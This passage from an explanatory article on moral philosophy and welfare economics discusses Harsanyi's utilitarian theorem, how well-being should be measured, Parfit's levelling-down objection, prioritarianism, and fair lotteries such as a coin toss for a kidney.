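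The defender could instead deny that a level of 4 is equally good for Ann and Bob. If we keep 0 and 10 as the endpoints and use each person's choices between gambles to set the levels in between, the level we called 4 becomes 6.3 for Ann and 1.6 for Bob. Both then maximize expected well-being. But we began by supposing that their lives at that level were equally good, and we have dropped that assumption only because they gamble differently.

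We can't easily keep the supposition and let them differ about risk. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality to Harsanyi's premises: if two outcomes differ only in who has which level of well-being, they are equally good. On the scales from 0 to 10, utilities add up to 16.3 if Ann is at 4 and Bob at 10, but to 11.6 if they trade places. No positive weights on their utilities make the totals match for every pair of levels. The premises can all hold only if the same attitude to risk is correct for everyone, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call incredible. They suggest that if one attitude has to fit everyone, risk neutrality stands out because it favours neither caution nor boldness. This gives Bernoulli's hypothesis some indirect support, but we could equally take the result as a reason to doubt one of the premises.

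### Do benefits get their size from weighing?

Broome concedes that Bernoulli's hypothesis looks implausible at first, because it implies that staking all your well-being on a fair double-or-nothing bet is no worse for you than keeping what you have. But he doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of how much better one thing is than another, as opposed to which is better. We can give these amounts a meaning by weighing benefits against each other.

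Suppose an apple is as good for Ann as an even chance of a banana or a coconut. If she swaps the apple for the gamble, she is equally likely to move up to a banana or down to a coconut, and the possible gain balances the possible loss. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Broome compares this to a pair of scales, with a banana and a coconut in one pan balancing two apples in the other. The gain from coconut to apple therefore equals the gain from apple to banana. If we measure amounts of good this way, they are vNM utilities, and Bernoulli's hypothesis is true by definition.

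Someone who accepts Sen's objection can explain in two ways why Ann turns down an even chance of a banana or a coconut. Either the loss is larger for her than the gain, or the two are equal and she cares more about avoiding the loss. Under expected utility theory, we cannot tell from any choices among gambles which explanation is right. Broome can reply that the two explanations are the same, because a benefit's size is just how much it counts when we weigh it.

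We can also measure well-being by weighing benefits to different people. Health economists use a version of this method called the person trade-off. If raising five people from a neutral state to a better one is as good as raising one person from neutral to a very good state, the better state is worth a fifth of the very good one. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that this method assumes we should add up well-being. It also leaves no room for a separate concern with equality. Suppose a planner thinks that a certain benefit to a badly-off person matters as much as three such benefits to well-off people. The method would then count the badly-off person's benefit as three times as large, so the planner's concern for the badly off would be included in the measure of well-being.

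Broome thought Harsanyi's theorem takes for granted that we can compare benefits between people. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey held in 1971 that we can derive the comparisons from people's own preferences and a social ranking that we judge to be fair. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reject both views. They argue that the numbers the theorem adds are contributions to the social score, and that the weights have already converted each person's utility into that common unit. Adding people's own good directly, they say, would make no more sense than adding lengths to masses. Harsanyi held that a rational and impartial person must act as if he compared benefits between people, even where the facts don't settle the comparison, just as a rational person must act as if he assigned probabilities to every hypothesis.

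Weymark (2005) replied to Broome in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*. He granted that a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse correctly identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he found that it gives no normatively compelling justification for treating utility as a measure of amounts of well-being. He also showed that another of Broome's proposals requires information about how strongly people prefer one thing to another, in addition to the axioms of expected utility.

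This extra information may not match people's choices between gambles, as with the earlier person who sees lives rated 4, 6 and 8 as evenly spaced but prefers a sure 6 to an even chance of 4 or 8. To exclude such cases, we need a further rule. In this example, the even chance would be at least as good as the sure 6 exactly when the step from 6 to 8 is at least as large as the step from 4 to 6. Fleurbaey and Mongin discuss a general rule of this kind and call it question-begging as a defence of Harsanyi, because it comes too close to assuming his conclusion.

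If Broome is right, Mennen's explanation holds for goods such as money, and any extra weight we want to give a benefit is already part of its size. If Weymark is right, we have no compelling reason to measure benefits by vNM utility. Mennen can then make only the weaker claim that a sum of vNM utilities is as averse to inequality in well-being as people are to risk in it.

### Did "well-being" have an exact scale?

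Greaves argues that Sen's question about whether vNM utility is well-being may never have had a definite answer. She compares it to asking whether a cubic package twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the volume or twice the area of a face. Everyone can agree on which package is bigger, but ordinary usage doesn't settle what "twice as big" means.

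In her view, people who wrote about well-being before the 1940s were in a similar position. They could say which lives were better and roughly compare amounts, for example by saying that a hundred dollars does more for someone very poor than for someone comfortable. But she tentatively concludes that their usage didn't pick out one exact scale. The scale from gambles fits what they said, but other scales may fit it too.

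Harsanyi and Sen may have talked past each other because they disagreed about what gives a word its meaning. Greaves suggests that Harsanyi wanted a procedure for measuring well-being, while Sen thought introspection was enough. She rejects both standards. Physicists can't define mass by a measurement procedure without also relying on ideas such as force. And we can't tell by introspection whether the prime minister's house is "blorg", a word nobody has used before.

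Greaves thinks Harsanyi did for "well-being" what some physicists did for "mass". Special relativity distinguishes rest mass from relativistic mass, and the way Newton's followers used the word doesn't determine which they meant. A textbook author who reserves "mass" for rest mass makes the old word more precise without giving it an unrelated meaning. Similarly, Harsanyi could stipulate that utility from gambles measures well-being, then use his theorems to show that the best outcome has the largest weighted sum of well-being, provided his premises are true. Greaves faults him mainly for not explaining that he was making a stipulation.

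Greaves's defence also requires the scale from gambles to be at least as good a candidate as its rivals. One rival scale is based on the number of distinguishable states of happiness between two feelings. Another is based on some physical quantity in the brain, such as how often certain neurons fire. Greaves sees no reason to think either would track how much a change matters. There might be many states between two feelings at the top of the scale and few between two at the bottom, even if we would ordinarily judge the gaps equal. The scale from gambles is at least based on judgements about which prospects are better.

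Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe a more serious rival, which ranks changes from one life to another by how good they are. A life is halfway between a neutral life and a good one if the change from the neutral life to it is as good as the change from it to the good life. We can then find the quarter points in the same way, and so on. The method doesn't use gambles, add up benefits across people or assume that well-being consists of pleasure. If we can rank changes consistently, the ranking may give us a scale that fits ordinary talk of well-being as well as vNM utility does.

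On Greaves's account, the claim that risk aversion explains all the value of equality in well-being is neither true nor false until somebody chooses a scale for well-being. If the scale comes from people's choices between gambles, the sum of their utilities from gambles doesn't depend on how a given total of well-being is distributed. That sum may be higher when well-being is more equal if the scale comes from ranking changes in well-being by size, because people are cautious. Her account doesn't affect what risk aversion explains about equality of money.

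It also leaves open which quantity people should have equal amounts of. In the packing example, we need the side length because the package has to fit through a door. Someone who values equality can say that fairness concerns well-being as measured by ranked changes, even if we use the word "well-being" for something else. That is a moral claim, so Harsanyi can't refute it by stipulating what the word means.

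### Starting from a utilitarian ranking

Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen by assuming the independent measure he asked for, an exact scale of well-being that allows comparisons between people and has nothing to do with gambles. An observer ranks sure outcomes by total well-being. Each person's vNM utility rises with their well-being, but along any curve. Fleurbaey and Mongin then assume that the observer can extend her ranking to gambles in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, which are that the ranking fits expected utility and that she is indifferent whenever everyone else is. They prove that each person's vNM utility must then rise in a straight line with well-being.

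Their proof uses a theorem about functional equations, but an example with Ann and Bob shows the idea. By Harsanyi's theorem, the observer's extended ranking follows a weighted sum of their vNM utilities. When outcomes are certain, the ranking must also follow total well-being. That total stays the same if Ann drops from 10 to 9 while Bob rises from 0 to 1, so Bob's gain in weighted utility must equal Ann's loss. The total also stays the same if Bob instead rises from 1 to 2, so this gain must equal the same loss. Bob's first two units of well-being therefore add the same amount of utility. The same reasoning applies to his other units, to smaller steps, and to Ann. It requires outcomes varied enough that one person's well-being can change while the other's stays fixed.

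Any other planner who meets Harsanyi's conditions for the same people also adds up their vNM utilities. Since these utilities are linear in well-being, she must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that the weights may be unequal. They see only two ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to deny that a utilitarian must extend her ranking to gambles under these conditions, but they think no utilitarian would defend this. The other is to reject expected utility or the Pareto principle, and they consider the objections to each serious. They therefore offer their result as an answer to Sen, not as a proof of utilitarianism.

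Greaves does not think this approach answers Sen's objection. If well-being has no exact scale apart from gambles, the numbers that the observer adds up don't refer to anything, even if we call them well-being.

Even if the numbers measure well-being, the reasoning also applies to an observer who cares about its distribution. Suppose she ranks sure outcomes by the sum of the square roots of people's well-being, as a prioritarian might. If she can extend that ranking to gambles under Harsanyi's conditions, the same steps show that people's vNM utility increases linearly with the square root of their well-being. Her attitude to inequality in well-being has to match people's attitude to risk in it, whichever ranking she starts from.

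If people are cautious about risks to their well-being, the utilitarian observer can't extend her ranking in the required way. This is why the planner who added up well-being chose a coin flip between 9 and 1 over a sure 4.5 for two people who both preferred the sure option. So Fleurbaey and Mongin's result supports a machine that ignores inequality in well-being only if people are neutral about risks to their well-being. Most participants in the study by Cooper and colleagues were not neutral, at least if we read the life satisfaction scale as evenly spaced.

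## Equality and priority as values in their own right

People who agree on how vNM utility relates to well-being can still disagree about whether unequal well-being makes an outcome worse. Those who think it does might believe that inequality has bad effects, that people dislike it, or that it is bad in itself. If people's utilities cover everything they care about, a planner who adds them up already counts the bad effects and the dislike, so only the belief that inequality is bad in itself gives her a reason to add an equality term.

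### The effects of inequality

Inequality can cause conflict and envy, and put some people in the power of others. The philosopher Thomas Nagel added that it weakens the self-respect of the worse off, and that equality helps members of a society have healthy, fraternal relations. Nagel offered these points as arguments for the intrinsic value of equality, but Parfit (1995) replies in *Equality or Priority?* that they show only that equality has good effects.

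A planner can count such effects without an equality term. Suppose that giving one person 10 units of utility and another none would start a feud that lowers each person's utility by 3. She should then record their utilities as 7 and −3. The total is now 4 instead of 10, so she prefers giving each person 4, for a total of 8.

To set aside the effects of inequality, Parfit imagines a divided world in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic and neither side knows the other exists. Either half of humanity has a well-being of 100 and the other half 200, or everyone has 140. The unequal world has the higher average, 150 against 140, and its inequality causes no envy or oppression. Anyone who still thinks it worse because of the inequality must think inequality bad in itself. Parfit finds it implausible that inequality is bad in itself only between people in contact, since those are exactly the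 cases in which it has its usual bad effects.

### When people's utilities already include equality

People often care about what others get, and their vNM utilities can reflect this too, because we derive those utilities from choices among gambles whose prizes can be whole outcomes. Suppose each person in the two-person example dislikes inequality enough to lower her utility by a quarter of the gap.

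| | Utility from own share | Complete utility | Sum of complete utilities | That sum minus half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person has 10, the other nothing | 10, 0 | 7.5, −2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| Each person has 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 8 | 8 |

A planner who adds the complete utilities prefers 4 each. She gives the same scores as the earlier planner who looked only at people's own shares and subtracted half the gap herself. But she doesn't overrule anyone, because both people now prefer the sure 4 too. The coin flip for 10 is now worth only 2.5 to each of them, the average of 7.5 and −2.5.

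If she also subtracts half the gap, as in the last column, she counts the same concern twice. She would then accept any sure amount above 0 in place of the coin flip, although both people prefer the flip to any sure amount below 2.5.

Adding complete utilities can also count the same concern many times. Suppose 100 onlookers, whose own shares stay the same, each lose utility equal to 1 per cent of the gap. Their losses lower the unequal outcome's total by another 10 points, so it now ranks below giving both people nothing.

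The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of counting in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what we ourselves get, from external preferences, about what other people get. If people who don't swim want a town to build a pool because they admire swimmers, a planner who counts their preference gives each swimmer the weight of an admirer's wish as well as his own. Harsanyi first wanted to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum, and later adopted Dworkin's distinction and excluded all external preferences. Both would therefore ignore the two people's dislike of the gap, whether it came from envy or from a sense of fairness.

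Leaving out these preferences creates a problem for anyone who relies on Mennen's unanimity argument. A planner who counts only each person's own share chooses the coin flip over the sure 4, by 10 to 8, even though both people prefer the sure 4 when everything they care about is counted. She therefore overrules everyone even without an equality term. She could add one without double counting, since she has removed people's own concern for equality from their utilities. But she would need a reason other than their dislike of inequality, because she has already decided not to count that dislike.

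### Equality as a good, and the levelling-down objection

Parfit's *telic egalitarians* think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. His *deontic egalitarians* object instead to inequality that someone has produced unjustly. Suppose we are about to share some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unequally among us. A telic egalitarian has a reason to redistribute them, but a deontic egalitarian may not, because nobody has acted wrongly. An equality term fits the telic view because it lowers an outcome's score however the inequality arose.

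Telic egalitarians also have to decide how to measure inequality. Parfit mentions comparing each person with the average, the median or the best-off. Suppose ten people each have either 0 or 10. If one person has 0, he is 9 below the average. If nine have 0, each is 1 below the average, which also adds up to 9, so the two situations are equally bad by this measure. If we compare people with the best-off instead, the shortfalls total 10 in the first situation and 90 in the second. Larry Temkin, the telic egalitarian whom Parfit discusses most closely, devoted much of his 1993 book *Inequality* to such patterns.

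The best-known argument against the telic view is Parfit's levelling-down objection, which we can set out in four steps:

1. Inequality is bad in itself.
2. If so, an outcome becomes better in at least one way whenever inequality disappears, whatever the cause.
3. Inequality would disappear if the better off lost their advantages and nobody gained anything.
4. Such a loss would not make the outcome better in any way.

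The first three steps imply that the loss would make the outcome better in one way, which contradicts the fourth. For instance, if some people can see and others are blind, a telic egalitarian has to say that it would be better in one way if everyone went blind. Many people find this impossible to believe and give up the first step.

Egalitarians often reply that equality is not the only value, and that universal blindness would be much worse on the whole. This gives them a consistent way to rank outcomes. For example, our earlier formula subtracts k times the gap from the total. With k = 0.6, it gives 200 to two people with 100 each, 240 to people with 100 and 200, and 192 to people with 70 and 200. A planner who uses it would never level down, but she would give up 70 units of total well-being to move from 70 and 200 to 100 each. Parfit calls egalitarians who reply this way moderates. He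 argues that their reply misses the objection, because the fourth step denies that levelling down is better in *any* way.

Temkin rejects the fourth step. He believes a world where only some people are blind is in some respect worse than one where everyone is, though he would not blind anybody. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, he traces the objection to a "person-affecting view", roughly that an outcome can't be worse in any way unless it is worse for someone. Parfit thinks Temkin's best counterexample is a world in which the most evil mass murderers fare better than the most benign saints. That seems bad, even if it is not bad for any of them.

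Parfit doesn't believe in retribution, but he concedes that "it would not have been better for him" is an inadequate reply to someone who thinks it would have been better if Hitler had secretly suffered for his crimes. Even so, he denies that the objection depends on the person-affecting view. We might think that keeping a promise can make things better without benefiting anyone, and still see nothing good in everyone going blind. Temkin's examples therefore remove one argument for the fourth step, but people who find that step obvious don't need the argument. Parfit thought the objection was very strong but not decisive.

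Some egalitarians say instead that inequality is bad for the worse off. Parfit answers that a European before the Atlantic crossings would then have benefited whenever disaster struck Americans he had never heard of, which is hard to accept. A deontic egalitarian avoids the objection because she can say we should remove inequality only when doing so helps the worse off. But she can't say that the unequal version of the divided world is worse, since nobody in it has done wrong.

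Mennen's warning is a separate problem, because it concerns gambles and applies even to planners who would never level down.

### Priority for the worse off

People who find the objection convincing can still favor the worse off. Parfit suggested that many who call themselves egalitarians really hold what he named the Priority View, now usually called prioritarianism. Its formula is

W = f(w₁) + f(w₂) + … + f(wₙ)

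where w₁ is the first person's well-being and f is a curve that rises but flattens. If f is the square root, raising someone from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the score, while raising someone from 100 to 101 adds only about 0.05. As Parfit put it, utility has diminishing marginal moral importance, just as resources have diminishing marginal utility.

He compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were below them. Likewise, a prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people at a low level of well-being, whether or not anyone else is at a higher one.

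Raising Ann from 4 to 9 shows how prioritarianism differs from egalitarianism. With square roots, this adds 1 to the score whatever Bob has. If we instead subtract half the gap from the total, it adds 7.5 when Bob is at 9, because it closes the gap, and only 2.5 when Bob is at 4, because it opens one. Now suppose Bob drops from 9 to 4 while Ann stays at 4. The prioritarian score falls from 5 to 4, and a prioritarian sees nothing good in the change. An egalitarian regrets Bob's loss but has to count the closing of the gap as one good thing about it.

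Prioritarians can also agree with egalitarians about the divided world if their curve bends sharply enough. The square root doesn't, because it gives totals, for one person from each side, of about 24.1 in the unequal world and 23.7 in the equal one. With f(w) = −1/w, the equal world is better, with a total of −0.0143 compared with −0.015.

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) describes a case that he thinks only prioritarians can explain. In one hell, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In another, a billion people each suffer for a minute. The second contains more suffering, about 1,900 years in total against 1,500, but Parfit finds the first clearly worse. Egalitarians can't explain why, because everyone in each hell fares equally badly. However, the two hells have different populations, and Parfit says at the end of the same article that his prioritarian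 principles don't apply when different people would exist. The example therefore supports prioritarianism less strongly than he suggests. In *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, O'Brien (2026) examines another case, found by Otsuka, that seems to favor prioritarians over egalitarians.

Prioritarians need to distinguish how large a benefit is from how much it counts, which Broome doubted we could do. Parfit replies that egalitarians need the same distinction, and he assumes it without defending it. If we grant it, a prioritarian's formula still may not contain an equality term in our sense. When people are risk-averse about their own well-being, a plain sum of their vNM utilities is already prioritarian, so the formula contains a separate equality term only if f is more concave than their utility functions.

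### One patient or two

The extra weight that prioritarians give to the worse off might just be risk aversion. *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* (Otsuka and Voorhoeve, 2009) presents two cases meant to show that concern for the worse off goes beyond risk aversion.

In the first case, one person will soon develop an impairment that is equally likely to be slight or very severe. She must choose a treatment before she finds out which. One treatment would cure the impairment only if it is slight. The other would help only if it is very severe, by making it somewhat less so. She could reasonably be indifferent between them, and so could a stranger acting on her behalf.

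In the second case, we know that one person has the very severe impairment and another has the slight one, and we can treat only one of them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve hold that we should now help the person with the very severe impairment.

We can assign the very severe impairment a vNM utility of 0 untreated and 2 treated, and the slight impairment a utility of 8 untreated and 10 treated. Each cell in the table lists the score for treating the very severe impairment, then the score for treating the slight one.

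| How the planner scores outcomes | One person, even chances | Two people, one with each impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 5 and 5: indifferent | 10 and 10: indifferent |
| Sum of square roots | 2.1 and 1.6: treat the very severe | 4.2 and 3.2: treat the very severe |
| Sum minus half the gap | 5 and 5: indifferent | 7 and 5: treat the very severe |

Only the last row fits both of their judgements. The person's vNM utilities already include her attitude to risk, and she is still indifferent. The possible benefits are the same size when there are two people, so risk aversion can't explain why we would then have a stronger reason to treat the very severe impairment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve appeal to the separateness of persons. A single patient's chance of a full cure partly compensates her for the risk of going without help, but with two patients that cure goes to somebody else.

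Their argument directly challenges Mennen's explanation of why equality is good. His defenders could reply that we forget the indifference when we picture the two patients, and wrongly assume that the more severely impaired one would benefit more. Greene and Baron thought people make a similar mistake about utility ratings. But the reply is harder to make here, because we are judging impairments and treatments and don't have to interpret a utility scale. In a later example, Voorhoeve stipulates that the better-off patient, Ben, would benefit slightly *more* than the worse-off patient, Aisha, and still finds it clear that we should treat Aisha.

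The second row of the table shows why Otsuka and Voorhoeve also reject prioritarianism. The planner who adds square roots prefers to treat the very severe impairment even when only one person is involved. If the cure for the slight impairment gave a utility of 10.2, the person would prefer that treatment, because its expected utility would be 5.1 against 5. But the planner would still score it at about 1.6, against 2.1 for treating the very severe impairment, so she would overrule the only person her choice affects. With one person there is no gap between people, so a planner who penalizes gaps can't make this mistake.

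A prioritarian might say that her curve applies to well-being, not to vNM utility. If the curve happens to match the person's caution, the prioritarian is indifferent when there is one person, as Otsuka and Voorhoeve think she may be, but she is then also indifferent when there are two. This is because her formula, whatever the curve, treats one person's two possible futures just as it treats two people.

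### The prioritarian replies

Parfit accepts that the formula treats the cases alike, and he defends the result for a single patient. If she is unconscious and we don't know what she wants, he thinks we should be cautious on her behalf and give extra weight to the outcome in which she would be worse off. If she is awake and prefers the riskier treatment, he says we should give it to her out of respect for her autonomy, even though the other treatment would make the outcome better. This removes the most awkward practical consequence of the view, but only for people who accept other moral principles alongside it, and a planner guided by the formula alone has no principle of autonomy.

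Parfit also argues that Otsuka and Voorhoeve are wrong to treat cases involving one person differently from cases involving several. Suppose Tom is equally likely to be very badly off, at 10, or very well off, at 80. We can choose an act that would raise him to 20 if he is badly off or one that would raise him to 91 if he is well off. Now add Ted, who will be badly off if Tom is well off and well off if Tom is badly off. Our choice would affect Ted in the same way. Otsuka thinks we should help whoever is badly off when both men are involved, but that we need not do so when Tom is alone. Yet Tom's prospects are the same in both cases, and Ted's are just like Tom's. Parfit asks why Tom, if he turns out to be badly off and we haven't helped him, would have a justified complaint only when Ted exists.

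Otsuka could answer that when both are involved, we can be certain of helping someone who is badly off. Parfit responds that certainty should not matter. If we ought to save ten lives rather than five when either rescue is certain to succeed, we also ought to choose an even chance of saving ten over an even chance of saving five.

An egalitarian can still give different answers without contradicting herself. If we subtract half the gap between the two men, helping whoever is badly off scores 70 and the alternative scores 60.5. If Tom is alone, helping has an expected score of 50 and the alternative 50.5, so the alternative is better. Her reason is that the gap itself is bad, not that Tom has a stronger complaint when Ted is there. Otsuka (2018), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off…*, allows for this kind of reason. He holds that what matters is not only whether we can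 justify our principles to each individual, but also how good a distribution is, regardless of who is in which position.

In the real world, Tom lives among other people. If most of them are at 50, helping him when he is badly off reduces inequality, so egalitarians would usually recommend it too. Otsuka and Voorhoeve grant this but ask us to set other people aside, because they object to the prioritarian's *reason* for helping Tom. Parfit therefore imagines a universe in which everyone must always be equally well off. Everyone is equally likely to suffer greatly or to be very happy. We can either relieve some of the suffering, if it comes, or provide a slightly larger benefit if everyone is happy. Parfit would relieve the suffering, even though inequality is impossible there. Someone who thinks we should choose the larger expected benefit in this case will side with Otsuka and Voorhoeve,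 and neither side has an argument that would persuade a person with the opposite intuition.

His most ambitious reply tries to explain why we should treat choices for one person and for two people differently. He imagines Jack, who is 40 and ill. A safe treatment would let him live to 70, while a risky one would let him live to 90 or 60, with equal chances. Suppose the risky one is only slightly better overall. We then learn that Jill is ill too and that both must have the same treatment. The safe one would let them both live to 70. With the risky one, there is an equal chance that Jack will die at 60 and Jill at 70 or that Jack will die at 70 and Jill at 90, so only Jack could lose by it and only Jill could gain.

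Otsuka and Voorhoeve say the risky treatment may now be wrong and that prioritarians can't explain why. Parfit answers that prioritarians can also give extra weight to people with worse *prospects*. When Jack is the only patient, the risky treatment raises his life expectancy from 70 to 75. When Jill is also a patient, it lowers his to 65 and raises hers to 80. More of the expected benefit then goes to Jill, who has the better prospects, so the reason for choosing the treatment is weaker.

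This works for Jack and Jill, but it replaces the simple formula with a view that gives priority both to bad outcomes and to bad prospects. It also doesn't fully explain the impairment cases. Both treatments give the single patient the same expected utility, so her prospects are equally good either way, and the priority for bad outcomes still favors treating the very severe impairment. Parfit can say that the reason to treat that impairment is stronger when there are two people, but not that we should be indifferent when there is one.

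Porter (*In Defence of the Priority View*, 2012) argues that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons because it doesn't treat a gain to one person as simply cancelling an equal loss to another. It may neglect the *unity* of each person, whose possible gains and losses all belong to the same life, but he thinks this doesn't straightforwardly count against it as a view about distributive justice. A prioritarian could then apply her priority weighting only when people's interests conflict and let individuals weigh their own risks as they like. She would agree with Otsuka and Voorhoeve about both impairment cases. But the weight she gave to a benefit would depend on whether someone else stood to lose, and Parfit designed the Priority View to avoid comparisons between people.

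## Fair chances and lotteries

Egalitarians and prioritarians disagree about how to compare what people end up with, but people may also care about the chances they had. Suppose a hospital has one donated kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin rather than just give the kidney to Ann, even though one patient goes without either way. The economist Peter Diamond (1967) used this judgement to argue against the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's article. He thought the coin was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake".

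### The coin and the axioms

Let the kidney have a utility of 10 for whoever gets it, and let going without have a utility of 0.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities of Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney | 5, 5 |
| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney | 10, 0 |

A planner who adds utilities with equal weights scores every cell at 10, so she is indifferent between the two rows. The same is true of any other planner whose ranking follows expected utility theory and who thinks it equally good for either patient to get the kidney.

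This follows from independence. The planner ranks "Bob gets the kidney" and "Ann gets the kidney" equally. If we mix each option, half and half, with "Ann gets the kidney", the first becomes the coin toss and the second still gives Ann the kidney for certain. Under independence, mixing both options with the same outcome doesn't change their ranking, so the planner must rank the coin toss and the certain gift to Ann equally.

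State dominance leads to the same result. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the kidney in both rows. If it lands tails, Bob gets it in one row and Ann in the other, and the planner considers these outcomes equally good. The two rows are therefore equally good however the coin lands.

Ex ante Pareto does not apply here, because Bob prefers the toss and Ann prefers to get the kidney outright. Someone who shares Diamond's judgement can therefore accept everything Mennen wrote about unanimity and reject only his axiom that the machine must maximize expected utility.

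A planner who adds utilities and is indifferent between the two patients may still toss a coin to prevent favoritism or to spare the loser some resentment. If the toss had neither effect and the delay reduced the kidney's benefit from 10 to 9.9, she would give the kidney to Ann at once. But someone who values fair chances might still toss the coin, although the kidney would then do slightly less good whoever received it.

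### Putting the unfairness into the outcome

Harsanyi maintained his position in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), where he called the axioms of expected utility "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions and held that a society should be at least as rational as its members. He had also argued in 1975 that giving artificial lotteries a moral role leads to very counterintuitive policies.

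Broome concedes more to Diamond. If a lottery makes the result fairer, he argues, we should say so when we describe the result. "Bob goes without after a fair toss" and "Bob goes without and never had a chance" are then different outcomes. Suppose the unfairness in the second lowers Bob's utility by 2. Giving Ann the kidney outright scores 10 − 2 = 8, while the toss scores 10 whichever way the coin lands. A planner who adds utilities therefore prefers the toss, without violating independence or state dominance.

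This reply needs an account of what the unfairness consists in. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that a utilitarian account of random selection is inadequate. In his view, fairness requires us to treat equal claims equally. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his remark that candidates who all get the same amount have been treated with perfect fairness, even if that amount is nothing. Destroying the kidney would thus be perfectly fair, so our reason not to destroy it must be something other than fairness. When a good can't be divided, Broome thinks a lottery gives each claim a kind of surrogate satisfaction, which can outweigh some loss of fairness in the result. Lazenby (2014) thinks it never can, so a lottery should decide only between results that are equally fair.

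The redescription keeps the planner consistent, but the theorem may then exclude little. If we can add whatever detail makes a ranking fit the axioms, no ranking violates them. Someone who chooses B over A and C over D in Allais's lottery could say that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is a worse outcome than simply getting nothing. The theorem would still require a designer to add up utilities, but it would no longer rule out a machine that cares about fairness. The designer would have to decide how large Bob's 2 units should be. If Bob doesn't mind how the hospital chooses, those units are the designer's addition, and Mennen's warning applies to them as it does to an equality term.

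Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, suggests a limit on what we may add to a person's utility. Bob's utility can include his having had a chance of winning, because that is a fact about him alone. The gap between Bob and Ann involves them both, so Fleurbaey prefers to account for it explicitly in the rule that combines utilities.

Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, see some truth in Broome's reply but also ask whether we can redescribe outcomes without contradiction. In Harsanyi's theorem, any outcome can be a prize in any gamble. But "Bob goes without and never had a chance" can't be a prize in a lottery that Bob might have won. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk would allow outcomes that are merely possible, but this one is impossible.

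*Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber, 2015) works out what happens if we judge each person's final situation partly by what might have happened to them. One of its examples blends what a person gets with what she could have expected. If we weight the two equally, the toss leaves the winner at 7.5 and the loser at 2.5, while giving Ann the kidney outright leaves the patients at 10 and 0. Both pairs add up to 10, so a planner who simply adds them is still indifferent. If the planner adds square roots instead, the toss scores about 4.3 and the outright gift about 3.2, so she prefers the toss. This preference respects state dominance, because once each person's situation is described this way, the toss gives a better result whichever way the coin lands.

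The planner can still overrule a preference that everyone shares. Suppose she could instead give each person a sure 4.8. She would score this at about 4.4 and choose it, although both people would rather toss the coin for 10. Fleurbaey and colleagues find that this conflict is general. Richer descriptions let a planner value fair chances and remain rational in their sense. But if she also cares about unequal results, she can't fully respect people's expected utilities, even where no inequality arises, unless her decision also depends on people who bear no risk and aren't affected by the choice.

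### Equality in what people can expect

Ex ante egalitarians keep the simple descriptions of outcomes but drop the requirement that the planner maximize expected utility. They care about equality in people's expected utilities, which are 5 and 5 with the toss and 10 and 0 without it.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, showed what such a planner's rule could look like. They kept Harsanyi's assumption that each person maximizes expected utility, and they required the planner to prefer any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody. In place of independence, they used two other conditions for pairs of gambles that the planner ranks equally:

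- A mixture with one third of the first gamble and two thirds of the second is as good as the reverse, and likewise for any other proportions. Independence implies this too.
- If somebody prefers the first gamble and somebody else prefers the second, an even mixture is better than either. Independence rules this out.

Along with a technical condition of continuity, these imply that the planner's score is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, meaning that it may contain squares and products of them but no higher powers. It rises with each person's expected utility and favors even mixtures. A simple example is

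W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂/10

where u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities of at least 0.

| | Expected utilities of Ann, Bob | W |
|---|---|---|
| Give Ann the kidney | 10, 0 | 10 |
| Lottery with a two-thirds chance for Ann | 6.7, 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Lottery with a one-third chance for Ann | 3.3, 6.7 | 12.2 |
| Fair coin | 5, 5 | 12.5 |
| A sure 4 for each | 4, 4 | 9.6 |

This planner has an equality term, the product in the formula, but Mennen's warning doesn't apply to her. She chooses the coin over a sure 4 each, as both people would, and she can never go against a unanimous preference because W rises whenever everyone's expected utility does. So a machine that gives up expected utility can have an equality term and still never make a choice that everyone opposes, as long as its score also rises whenever everyone's expected utility does.

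Epstein and Segal point out that extending their first condition to three equally ranked gambles would make the coin worthless again, so the departure from independence matters even though it may look small. They reject the extension because a third gamble can disturb the balance between the other two.

The best-known objection to ex ante egalitarianism is that it implies the planner should keep tossing the coin. Suppose it lands heads and the hospital is about to give Ann the kidney. Under the formula, another toss scores 12.5 and keeping the result scores 10, so the planner should toss again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so Ann would never get the kidney.

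The economist Mark Machina was among those who noted this inconsistency over time. According to Fleurbaey, Epstein and Segal answered that decisions can depend on the past. The planner should work out expected utilities once, before the first toss, and keep to the result. Bob has had his chance, so he has no claim to another. Two planners facing the same choice between patients may then rightly act differently if one of them has already tossed a coin.

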